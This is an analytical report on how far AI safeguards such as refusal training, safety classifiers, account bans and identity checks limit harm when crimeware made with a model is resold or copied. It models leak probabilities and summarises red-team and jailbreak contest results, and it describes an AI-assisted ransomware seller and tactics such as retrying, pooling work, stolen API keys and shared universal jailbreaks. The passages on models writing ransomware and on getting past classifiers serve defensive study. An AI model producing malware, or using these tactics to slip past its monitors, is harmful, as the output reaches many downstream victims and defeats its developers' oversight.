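# How far per-query AI safeguards limit harm when criminals resell and copy what a model produces

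## What safeguards check, and how criminal tools change hands

Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, try to stop criminals from using them to write harmful software. They do much of this with per-query safeguards, which check one request or reply at a time and block any that looks dangerous. They also watch accounts for signs of misuse and close the ones that break their rules. These measures apply to people who use the model, but crimeware, which is software made or sold for committing crimes, often ends up with people who do not. One person can get a harmful tool out of a model, and many others can then buy, rent or copy it. How much harm the safeguards prevent therefore depends partly on what happens to a tool after it leaves the model.

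The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a seller of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for restoring them. Anthropic tracks the seller as GTG-5004 and places them in the United Kingdom. They have been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025, and their first sales post dates from 17 January. They advertised the ransomware as ready-to-run files for $400. A full kit, which added a web console and the software for controlling infected machines, cost $800. A separate program for hiding other Windows software from antivirus products cost $1,200. Anthropic saw these advertised prices but published no count of buyers or victims.

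Anthropic judged that the seller depended on Claude almost completely. The person did not appear able to implement encryption, work with Windows internals or fix faults in the code without the model's help, and the product became more sophisticated in stages as the prompting continued. Anthropic inferred this dependence from the seller's use of Claude and could not see what help the person got elsewhere. Whether or not the seller had other help, someone with little apparent skill was marketing ransomware that Anthropic's analysts considered capable. The company banned the account and added new ways to detect when someone uploads, modifies or generates malware on its platform. It did not give a date for the ban.

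The seller was what this report calls the *maker*, the person who gets a harmful tool out of a model, and each buyer who attacked someone with it was a *user*. A user of this ransomware did not need a Claude account and sent Claude no requests, so safeguards had nothing to refuse and there was no account to ban. Banning the maker may well have hurt the business, because a seller who cannot fix the product alone will struggle with *upkeep*, the changes a tool needs as software companies patch flaws and defenders learn to detect it. But a ban does not disable the copies that customers already have.

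### What each protection looks at, and when

The earliest safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train a model further, on examples of how it should respond, until it declines harmful requests. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* gives an overview of this and related methods. The training happens before release but takes effect only when a request arrives, and the model then has little information beyond the conversation. This makes requests for software hard to judge, because code that encrypts every file on a disk can be used in a privacy product or as the core of a ransomware program.

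Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests, replies or both during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each to detect one type of harm. A classifier that detects a likely attempt to write malware can trigger extra instructions that steer Claude's reply, or it can stop the reply in a narrow set of cases. The classifiers need to be efficient because they have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes two refinements. The first is classifiers that read a reply in the context of its conversation, which makes harmful content harder to disguise but still doesn't cover anything outside the conversation. The second is a cascade in which a check that needs more computation runs only on content that a lighter check has flagged.

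Deciding what a classifier should block is a policy choice, and a hard one in cybersecurity. Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5, set out in July 2026, sort requests into four groups. The prohibited group includes ransomware and, more generally, developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware. Writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, is "high-risk dual use" because security professionals do it too. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block that as well, until the company has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. The other two groups are low-risk dual-use work and benign work. The company also sets a "safety margin", blocking many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. GTG-5004's goods would clearly fall in the prohibited group, so the classifiers are meant to block requests for them, but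 this doesn't show how often they succeed.

Account bans depend on an account's behavior, not on the content of any single message. Anthropic looks for patterns of violations and responds with warnings or, in severe cases, termination. Bans usually follow some misuse, but they can come before it. On 22 October 2024, a North Korean group known for hiding malware in fake job interviews opened four accounts using internet addresses already linked to North Korea. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before either had sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two. The group lost access to Claude, but its campaign continued and has since claimed more than 140 victims, by outside researchers' count.

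AI companies check customers' identities either as a condition of greater access or in response to suspected abuse. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, keeps baseline safeguards for all users but began a pilot of looser treatment for cybersecurity defenders with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals who want this treatment must pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those banks use, and since September 2026 they must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey. Everyone else keeps standard access. For its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI described three access tiers, with stronger verification for the most permissive. Anthropic may demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale of Claude, and it bans accounts that fail the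 check, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

Both versions can miss criminals who use stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model on a customer's account, because the activity appears under the customer's name. Anthropic found a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. An identity check would have verified the keys' rightful owner and missed the hacker.

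Usage monitoring looks across many requests or accounts, often after the replies have gone out. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together, which can expose misuse that no single exchange reveals. It also groups conversations by topic to see how common a given harm is, and its investigators follow hacker forums and compare what they find with activity on the platform. Of all these safeguards, only the forum work can observe a tool after it has left the model, because investigators can see sales posts that a classifier can't.

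Monitoring across requests needs stored data. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page for its most capable models, set a minimum retention period of 30 days in June 2026, explaining that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Business customers who had been promised zero retention could no longer have it for these models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a later plan to keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1.

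Safeguards also vary in speed. Some monitoring can interrupt work in progress. For example, OpenAI lists monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity among the safeguards for its Astra model. When review comes later, the tool may already be in circulation. In one 2025 case that Anthropic measured, malware samples reached a public scanning site within two hours of Claude writing the code.

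All these protections depend on a company standing between the user and the model, but anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run it without going through a company. Clifford notes that changing a few lines of code can often disable such a model's filters, and that its developer has no reliable way to oversee how people use it.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A *narrow* jailbreak unlocks a single behavior, while a *universal* one unlocks a whole class of behaviors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a minor grade below these for prompts that reach only into the safety margin and so obtain something that was probably harmless anyway. Under a definition Anthropic used in 2025, a universal jailbreak had to extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain.

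Developers do not expect to prevent all jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to catch and shut down those that succeed. The company considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker.

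This reasoning holds well for an attacker who needs the model's help at every step of an intrusion, but less well for someone making a product. GTG-5004's kit had several distinct parts, so the maker of a similar kit needs either one broad jailbreak or a handful of narrow ones. Relying on narrow jailbreaks makes the work harder, but only until the product is finished. After that, the maker can sell any number of copies without another jailbreak.

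Anthropic's draft severity scale from July 2026 scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find the technique. None of these factors covers people who might use the finished output without ever prompting the model, so the score could leave out the harm they do. However, assessors may raise a score when a specific output is dangerous enough by itself, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. The draft's example is a newly discovered flaw in widely used software, and a tool with a large resale market seems to be a similar case.

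### Product, service and source release

How far a tool spreads depends on what its maker hands over.

Someone who sells a finished *product* gives the buyer working files, as in GTG-5004's $400 offer. The buyer can use the files repeatedly and pass them on, and the seller has no sure way to prevent this. The seller normally keeps the source code, the human-readable version a programmer needs to change the program, so buyers depend on the seller for new versions. Anthropic filed the case under "ransomware-as-a-service", but the items on the price list appear to be goods for the buyer to keep. The seller also offered to disguise customers' files privately, to order, so a single business can evidently combine different forms of sale.

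In a *service*, the operator keeps the code and customers pay to use it. Criminals have often obtained exploit kits, which try several exploits on each visitor to a web page, this way. Customers who never receive the program cannot copy it, so the operator controls how far it spreads and can cut anyone off. This also gives defenders a single target. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports a recent example, in which someone on a hacking forum was selling subscriptions to an AI service without the usual restrictions. The security company Sophos found that the service could generate malware, according to the report. The operator controls access only to the generator, because subscribers receive the malware it writes as files, which they can sell.

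Banning an account disrupts a service more if the service still needs the model once it is running. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency whose political line appeared to depend on who was paying. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles, a measured count, which Claude had written or rewritten. The agency's clients did not need to prompt Claude, but the agency had to do so for each new article, so removing its account cut off that supply for every client at once. If a model helped to write a rented exploit kit two months ago, however, the operator already has the code, and banning the operator's account affects only later improvements.

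In a *source release*, other people obtain a malware tool's source code or its builder, a program that produces customized copies of the malware without any coding. The maker may publish it, or a rival or disgruntled partner may leak it, and after that nobody controls further copying. People with the source code can also repair and modify the tool without the maker, while those with only a builder can make only the changes it was designed to allow. Something close to this has happened with software that directs AI agents through the stages of an attack. Anthropic found several operations running on public frameworks of this type or on versions adapted from them. These frameworks still call a model each time they run, so safeguards can have some effect on them, whereas leaked ransomware code runs without a model.

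### The quantities an estimate needs

Estimating what safeguards achieve against tools that spread like this requires several quantities. One is the chance that at least one maker gets a working tool out of the model. This differs from the share of harmful requests that a classifier blocks, because a maker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Another is the tool's *reach*, the number of users it gains after someone first makes it, which varies with the form in which it changes hands. A third is the tool's lifetime, since a tool that defenders can detect within a week does less damage than one that works for a year. Lifetime depends on whether anyone can maintain the tool.

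The last is the *baseline*, the harm that would occur without the model. Anthropic illustrates it with a hypothetical jailbreak involving Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have rated as serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would rate zero for capability gain, since every scanner detects the flaw.

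The public record on GTG-5004 shows that a working tool existed, but not how widely it spread or how long it lasted. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the maker could not have produced the ransomware without AI, but a buyer with $400 might still have found something similar from another seller.

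## Changing the risk calculation to allow for resale

The simplest way to estimate harm is to multiply the number of people who try, each person's chance of success, and the damage each success does. By this estimate, a safeguard that cuts the chance of success by 99% also cuts the harm by 99%. This is correct when every attacker has to get the model's help directly. When one maker can supply the other attackers, the estimate can be badly wrong, and the size of the error depends largely on how many makers are trying.

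### The uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a careful version of the multiplication. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit in a given setting. The paper's hypothetical developer wants to show this for an AI assistant that could help people do serious harm if it had no safeguards. Testers can measure how hard the safeguards are to get past, but as the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, a company also needs to know what that measurement implies for deciding whether to release the model. The "uplift model" converts the measurement into expected harm per year.

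The attacker in the model is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means that this person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The inputs are:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage from each successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time that people are willing to invest
- p(t), the chance of success for someone who invests time t, with separate curves for no assistant (p_none), an assistant without safeguards (p_pre) and an assistant with them (p_post)
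- Q, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day to an assistant without safeguards
- E(r), the total time a novice loses to evading safeguards while getting r requests answered

Experts estimate most of these, with help from tests of what the model can do. E(r) comes from a red team, people the developer pays to defeat the safeguards. Constant account bans would disrupt the test, so the developer tells red teamers when they would have been banned instead of banning them. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban.

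The risk from the safeguarded assistant is

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries, from people who give up after a fortnight to people who persist for a year. Multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying that number by the damage per success gives the expected harm.

The developer obtains p_post by shifting the curve for the unprotected assistant:

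p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Making r requests takes r/Q days without safeguards and E(r) days longer with them, so the novice reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later. The delay doesn't make the help any worse, so in this model safeguards reduce harm only by making some people run out of patience.

The assistant's contribution, U, is what remains after subtracting the harm that would have happened without it:

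R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

U = R(post) − R(none)

The paper's equation for R(none) uses p_pre instead of p_none, evidently by mistake. The paper defines R(none) as the risk with no assistant deployed, and it calls for expert estimates of p_none, a curve that appears in none of the printed equations. Using the printed equation would mean subtracting the risk of an unprotected assistant from the risk of a protected one. Since safeguards can only slow people down, the result could never be above zero, and even a very dangerous assistant would appear to add no risk.

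An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and each success does $1 million of damage. The project takes 200 requests at 10 a day, so a novice using an unprotected assistant can finish in 20 days, with a 10% chance of success. Safeguards add 30 days. If 40% of people would spend 20 days on the project but only 5% would spend 50, safeguards reduce expected harm from $4 million a year to $500,000. Without any assistant, the project takes 60 days. If 2% of people would spend that long, expected harm is $200,000 a year. The protected assistant therefore adds $300,000 a year in expected harm, compared with $3.8 million for an unprotected one.

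### A jailbreak with three months' warning

Safeguards that hold on release day may fail later, so Clymer and colleagues also simulated their sudden collapse. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times. After someone releases a universal jailbreak at a chosen time, the assistant helps everyone as if it had no safeguards. Risk climbs gradually because people partway through a project still have to finish it. In the paper's example run, annual risk crosses the limit after three months. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which leaves two months to spare. The three months come from example settings rather than measurements, and Clymer and colleagues call the one month arbitrary.

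The margin exists because the projects are slow. The paper acknowledges that a month would be too long if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. It also warns that this kind of safety case is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and it leaves fast-moving threats as an open question. Some malware moves this fast, such as the samples that went from Claude to a public scanning site within two hours.

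Resale creates a problem even when the tool takes weeks to make. Restricting access after a month stops unfinished projects, but it has no effect on a tool that someone finished in the third week and has already sold. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts. If makers can sell what they produce, an easy jailbreak will probably attract more makers.

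### The assumptions that fail

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

Of the assumptions in the risk calculation, resale most seriously violates the one that each attempt is independent. When novices work alone, one person's success doesn't help anyone else. Once tools are for sale, a single success can equip hundreds of people who would have failed on their own, while a second may only offer the same people another product.

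Resale also breaks several other assumptions. The model assumes that nobody causes large-scale harm with less than two weeks' work, but a buyer may need only an afternoon. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly, but attacks with a purchased tool begin after the tool's release and may come in a burst. It lets the assistant affect risk only through the time an attempt takes, so it leaves out the tool's price and whether anyone is selling one. The remaining assumptions are that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, at a fixed daily rate, and gain nothing from extra requests. These may be roughly true of a maker, although one with customers has reasons to keep asking. They don't apply to a buyer, who makes no requests.

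One way to account for resale is to keep the equations but enlarge D, so that the damage from a success includes the harm done by every customer. This works well when successes are rare. But if 1,000 makers each have a 50% chance, the expected number of successes is 500, and the calculation counts the same pool of customers 500 times. If safeguards cut each maker's chance to 0.5%, the expected number falls to five, and the customers are counted five times. The estimated harm falls by 99%, although the customers would almost certainly have a tool in both cases. This double counting is acceptable to a developer who wants an upper limit on harm, but not to someone measuring how much the safeguards achieved, because it makes them look far more effective than they are.

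The same difficulty arises in a model built specifically for cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from nine kinds of attack, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The paper leaves out safeguards, on the grounds that determined attackers can currently get past them, but suggests later adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access to the model. Halving that probability would always halve the estimated harm, even if most attackers got their tools secondhand.

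Murray and colleagues recognize that their method fits criminal supply chains poorly. One of their scenarios involves an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into organizations and sells the stolen login details. The broker's work ends when the details go on sale, but much of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses them for something like a ransomware attack. The team had to estimate that last stage more roughly than the others. They propose chaining models, with the output of the broker model feeding into a ransomware model. A chain would capture the harm buyers cause, but it would still need a rule for cases where several sellers serve the same buyers.

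### A formula for a tool that spreads

Let M be the number of people who would attack someone if they had the tool, q a maker's chance of getting a working version out of the model, and h the harm each user does. If all M people must make the tool themselves, the expected number who succeed is M × q, and

harm without resale = M × q × h

This is a shorter form of the uplift model's R(post), with M replacing a, h replacing D and q replacing the integral. We still have to subtract the baseline, as in that model.

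Now suppose that n people try to make the tool and that any of them who succeeds will pass it on. One maker fails with probability 1 − q. If the makers' attempts are independent of each other, all n fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When that happens, the tool reaches a share s of the M people who would use it:

harm with resale = (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) × s × M × h

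The formula assumes that makers succeed or fail independently, but that users either all get the tool or all go without it. It also assumes that one working tool is enough, so later successes add nothing to the risk.

If safeguards cut q from 0.5 to 0.005 (values invented for illustration), harm without resale falls by 99% regardless of how many people are involved, but with resale the reduction depends on n.

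| Makers who try | Chance of at least one tool, q = 0.5 | Chance of at least one tool, q = 0.005 | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.9% | 95% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 39% | 61% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The values of s, M and h are the same with and without safeguards, so they affect the amount of harm but not the percentages. If 10,000 people would use the tool, half of them can get it through resale and each does $1,000 of harm, total harm without safeguards is about $5 million whether or not anyone resells. With safeguards and no resale, it is $50,000. With safeguards and resale, it is about $244,000 for 10 makers, $2 million for 100 and $4.97 million for 1,000.

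The chance of a leak depends on how the number of people trying compares with 1/q, the average number of attempts needed for one success, which here is 200. When far fewer than 200 people try, the chance is almost proportional to q and the safeguards keep nearly all their value, but when far more try, someone almost certainly gets through. To hold the chance of a leak to 1% against 1,000 makers, the safeguards would have to lower q to about 1 in 100,000, which is 500 times lower than 0.005.

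Schneier (2016) described this pattern in *Class Breaks*. One skilled person can work out how to attack a whole class of systems, write software that does it and give the software to people without the skill. He contrasted the insurance risk of burglaries and house fires, which strike a few homes each year, with that of floods, which hit the whole neighborhood or nobody. Resale makes misuse more like a flood. With 10 makers a year and q at 0.005, the expected harm is about 5% of the maximum, but that is an average over roughly nineteen years with no tool for every year in which the tool reaches all its customers. A year with no tool is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards are good enough. Schneier added that attackers, unlike floods, adapt to defenses, so treating every attempt as equally likely to succeed probably overstates how well the safeguards work.

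Copy protection for music, films and software is an older example of a similar problem. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, assumes that some fraction of users will always defeat any copy protection, after which everyone else can copy the unlocked file. The comparison overstates the risk for AI companies in one respect. A film studio sends every customer a locked copy of the finished film, so n is the whole audience. An AI company has no finished ransomware to hand out, and a maker has to get the model to write it, so far fewer people are in a position to leak it.

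### The delay that safeguards buy

A yearly total doesn't show when the first tool appears. If makers start 1,000 attempts a year, evenly spaced, and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the first success takes an average of 200 attempts, or about 73 days. If each has a 50% chance (q = 0.5), it takes an average of two attempts, or about 18 hours. In the 0.5% case, there is a 50% chance that the first tool arrives within about 50 days and a 10% chance that it takes more than about 168 days. These figures leave out the time needed to finish an attempt, which would lengthen both waits.

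The delay is worth more than the 0.7% shown in the table. If users do harm at a steady rate from the day the first tool appears until the end of the year, safeguards reduce the first year's harm by about 20%, because users spend about a fifth of the year without the tool. The benefit is gone in the second year, unless the tool has stopped working by then. Defenders can gain more if they use the delay well, for example to repair the flaw that the tool exploits.

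The delay depends heavily on the number of attempts. The average delay is two years with 100 attempts a year and about 37 days with 2,000. The AI Security Institute expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to rise while a model is in use, so the actual delay is likely to be shorter than one calculated at release.

Delay also loses its value once people can get equivalent help elsewhere. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) makes this argument about a proposal for AI systems to report malicious prompts to the authorities. Companies could make their systems do this, but models running on people's own computers would not, so the essay concludes that reporting would gain "a few months at best". It gives no calculation for that figure. Still, the reasoning sets a separate limit on any delay. If an open-weight model could produce the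 same tool in 30 days, only the first 30 of the 73 days count.

### When makers share a jailbreak

Copying a universal jailbreak differs from copying a finished tool because people who receive a way past the safeguards can make tools of their own. Biddle and colleagues drew a similar distinction for copy protection. If one person unlocks a film, that film spreads, but if the method works on everyone's player, all the films are exposed, a weakness they called "break-once, break everywhere".

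Criminals already sell access to AI services whose safeguards have been bypassed. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, made up of creators, providers and end users. Members altered the capabilities of AI services and resold access, with detailed instructions for producing harmful content, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The case shows a trade in access and instructions but provides no evidence about how well the same methods would work for malware.

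Sharing a jailbreak raises q for every maker at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a jailbreak becomes public this year and returns every maker to q = 0.5, and q otherwise stays at 0.005. If each user must make their own tool, the reduction in harm drops from 99% to 89%. With resale and 10 makers, it drops from 95% to 86%. With 1,000 makers, the jailbreak has little effect because at least one of them would almost certainly have made the tool without it.

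However, a link between makers can also make a leak less likely. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that each of 1,000 makers has an independent 0.5% chance of success, which makes a leak 99% likely. It could also mean that there is a 1% chance of a jailbreak that all of them can use, in which case half succeed, and that otherwise nobody does. The average is the same, but the chance of a leak is only 1%. Real safeguards probably lie somewhere in between, since makers copy each other's methods and also try their own. To estimate the chance of a leak, a tester therefore needs to know both the average success rate and whether the safeguard's failures had a common cause.

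Safeguards are easier to repair when many makers rely on the same jailbreak, because one repair can shut them all out. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

### When a tool needs many replies

A complete ransomware kit may take dozens of useful replies, and safeguards have a chance to stop each one. If a tool needs k replies and each gets through independently with probability b, a maker who asks only once for each part succeeds with probability q = bᵏ. For a tool that needs 20 replies, even safeguards that let 77% of requests through reduce q to about 0.5%.

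Few makers would give up after one refusal. If they can try three times for each part, with the same 77% chance each time, q rises to about 78%. The important quantity is therefore the time, money or accounts a maker loses with each further try, which E(r) in the uplift model is meant to capture. This makes the model's integral a reasonable source for q when a tool takes many steps. Long projects also produce more activity for usage monitoring to detect.

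Makers can weaken this protection by pooling their work. If one person gets the encryption code and another the control software, neither needs to complete the whole series. The formula's n separate makers then become a smaller number of teams, each with a higher q.

### When several tools compete for the same users

The resale formula gives the first successful tool the whole share s and assumes that later ones reach nobody new. That suits a market in which every seller advertises to the same buyers. At the other extreme, each tool reaches its own random share of the M potential users, because sellers work through different forums, languages or private contacts. Any given user then gets the tool from a particular maker with probability q × s, and

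harm with separate customer groups = (1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ) × M × h

If 1,000 makers each have a probability q of producing a working tool, and each working tool reaches 20% of users, then nearly every user has a tool when q is 0.5. If safeguards lower q to 0.005, about 63% of users have one, so harm falls by 37%. The reduction is only 0.7% when all the tools compete for the same users, and 95% when each tool reaches only 1% of users.

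Safeguards are still valuable when sellers each offer a kit privately to a few dozen customers. Each additional kit then equips people who would otherwise have gone without, so cutting the number of makers who succeed from 500 to five would prevent most of the harm. The same 99% reduction would achieve almost nothing if one of the remaining makers released a ransomware builder that anyone could download free, because a second tool would add little.

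## Estimating the chance that a maker gets a working tool

The resale formula needs a value for q, the chance that one maker gets a working tool out of the model. Developers don't publish this number, but they do publish results from safeguard tests, in which people or programs try to get forbidden help from a model while the developer records how often they succeed and how long they take. These results give only a wide range for q, and the range depends heavily on who did the testing.

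### How a safeguard test works

A test begins with a set of tasks that the safeguards should block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the technical report released with the model, describes tasks such as exploiting software flaws, developing ransomware and breaking into a target system. They ranged from a few steps to long sessions. Anthropic chose tasks that its older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 models could usually complete, so that a tester's failure would suggest that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the ability.

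The developer then needs people to try to break the safeguards. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that runs AI security contests, offered rewards for successful jailbreaks. Contestants could use other software, including other AI models, but the model under test had to do all the key intellectual work. The public contest used Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June 2026 it had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two narrow ones succeeded, both on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic continued that contest and paid participants by the hour to keep them engaged.

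A good test also records how many hours each tester has spent by the time the model has fulfilled one request, ten requests and so on. This curve is E(r) in the uplift model. The time to the first success can be misleading on its own. Suppose that a universal jailbreak takes 60 hours to find and then five minutes per request, while narrow jailbreaks take three hours per request (invented figures). The first success comes about twenty times sooner with a narrow jailbreak, but a maker who needs 20 replies spends about 60 hours either way, and one who needs 200 spends about 77 hours with the universal jailbreak and 600 with the narrow ones.

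Bans need a separate score because the procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose counts them without enforcing them. Suppose a tester takes 40 hours and would have lost six accounts, each of which takes three hours to replace. The real attack would then take 58 hours (these figures are also invented). The published results for the newest models leave out this effect of bans. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a range of responses to a suspicious account, from extra monitoring and stricter blocking to suspension, but neither it nor Anthropic's contest results give a figure for how long a persistent attacker could keep an account.

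### What testers achieved in 2026

The most skilled outside testers did much better than the contest crowd. Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's launch safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak that produced single answers about finding and exploiting flaws. In about two more days they extended it to several steps of an attack, though it worked only some of the time. They could not reliably get complete long tasks before the release. The Institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing period was short and it was still adapting its methods.

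The Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July. The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop, and some let the model complete long tasks in exploit development. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific jailbreaks, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Unlike a criminal, its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each request.

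| Testers | Safeguards under test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Similar to Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | About 1,000 hours (estimated) | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| 10a Labs | Similar to Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Similar to Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting earlier work | A working exploit for a Firefox flaw |
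| Trajectory Labs | Similar to Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | About five more days | No universal jailbreak, some single answers |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then some multi-step work |
| AI Security Institute | GPT-5.6 | Often hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The 10a Labs result is most directly relevant to a ransomware seller. Its testers found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of the work once enough pieces appeared together, not just to risky keywords. That should make a kit with many parts harder to produce than a single component, at least within one conversation. But twenty hours is a short project for someone who hopes to make a living from the kit.

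Jailbreaks took far less time a couple of years ago, at least on some topics. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's. The Institute expected a novice to take far longer. It also found that safeguards outside biology were often much easier to get past, and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports times of five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer's result in one field is therefore a poor guide to q for malware. The Institute attributed the differences mostly to how much work companies had put into their defenses, and it found little relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

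### Why a block rate is not a maker's chance of failure

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates measure refusal training, before any classifier acts, and do not mean that a maker using Astra has an 8.5% chance of getting a tool.

Suppose that a tool needs 20 useful replies and that each request succeeds or fails independently. The maker needs about 49 requests on average at the lower refusal rate and about 235 at the higher one. If the maker can keep asking without penalty, q is close to 100% for either model. If each refusal carries a 1% chance of a ban that ends the project, the chance of finishing is about 75% at the lower refusal rate and 13% at the higher one. The 20 replies and the 1% are invented for illustration. A maker who can spread requests across accounts would do better.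 In this example, better refusal training helps mainly because it produces more refused requests for the company to act on.

Repeated attempts may also not be independent. A pass rate of 8.5% could mean that any request succeeds about one time in twelve, so retrying would improve the maker's chances. It could also mean that the model always helps with a twelfth of the requests on the test list and never helps with the rest. Retrying would then be useless, and the maker would succeed only if the model helps with the parts the tool needs. Developers could settle this by publishing how often the same request succeeds when a tester repeats it.

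Even a low success rate adds up over many attempts. According to Raconteur, the AI Security Institute evaluated 22 models and found all of them vulnerable. The evaluations covered 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviors, or about one for every 29 attempts.

A block may also come after the model has done useful work. Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on a benchmark of exploit writing, but only after 27 turns on average. The maker keeps whatever the model has shown them by then. In a separate test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 turns for each of a set of short tasks. It completed 73% of them against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic played down the 5% because many of the tasks were simple. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes the company's example of a simple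 task, encrypting files on a remote server, which is one of the parts a ransomware seller needs.

Tester hours are a better starting point for estimating q than block rates. Suppose a maker works for 40 hours and each hour brings the same small chance of success, whoever is working. Testers found two narrow jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, or one per 500 hours, which would give this maker about an 8% chance of finding one. They found no universal jailbreaks, but this doesn't show the chance is zero. If the true rate were one per 330 hours, a 1,000-hour test would still find none about 5% of the time, and the maker's chance would be about 11%. These are rough figures based on Anthropic's own estimate of the hours, and a narrow jailbreak may yield only one part of a tool.

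The same arithmetic shows how much testing it would take to confirm that q is low. To be 95% confident that q for this maker is below 0.005, the figure used earlier to illustrate strong safeguards, testers would have to spend about 24,000 hours without a success. To confirm that it is below 1 in 100,000, roughly the level needed to protect against 1,000 makers, they would need about 12 million hours. Anthropic said that all testing of Fable 5's safeguards before launch, including testing by outsiders, took "thousands of hours". Human testing on this scale can show that q is dangerously high, but it can't show that q is low enough to protect against many makers.

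Hours spent by different people are not really interchangeable, either. The Institute's experts got further in three days than the contestants did in 1,000 hours, although the contestants had no programming access to automate their attempts and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Differences in skill matter more when makers can sell what they produce. In an invented example, if 100 makers each have a 0.1% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 10% of the time. If one of them is replaced by an expert with a 20% chance, the figure rises to about 28%. A test with ordinary users would miss most of that risk, so for tools that spread, the best testers' results deserve more weight than the average.

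### The recall of Claude Fable 5

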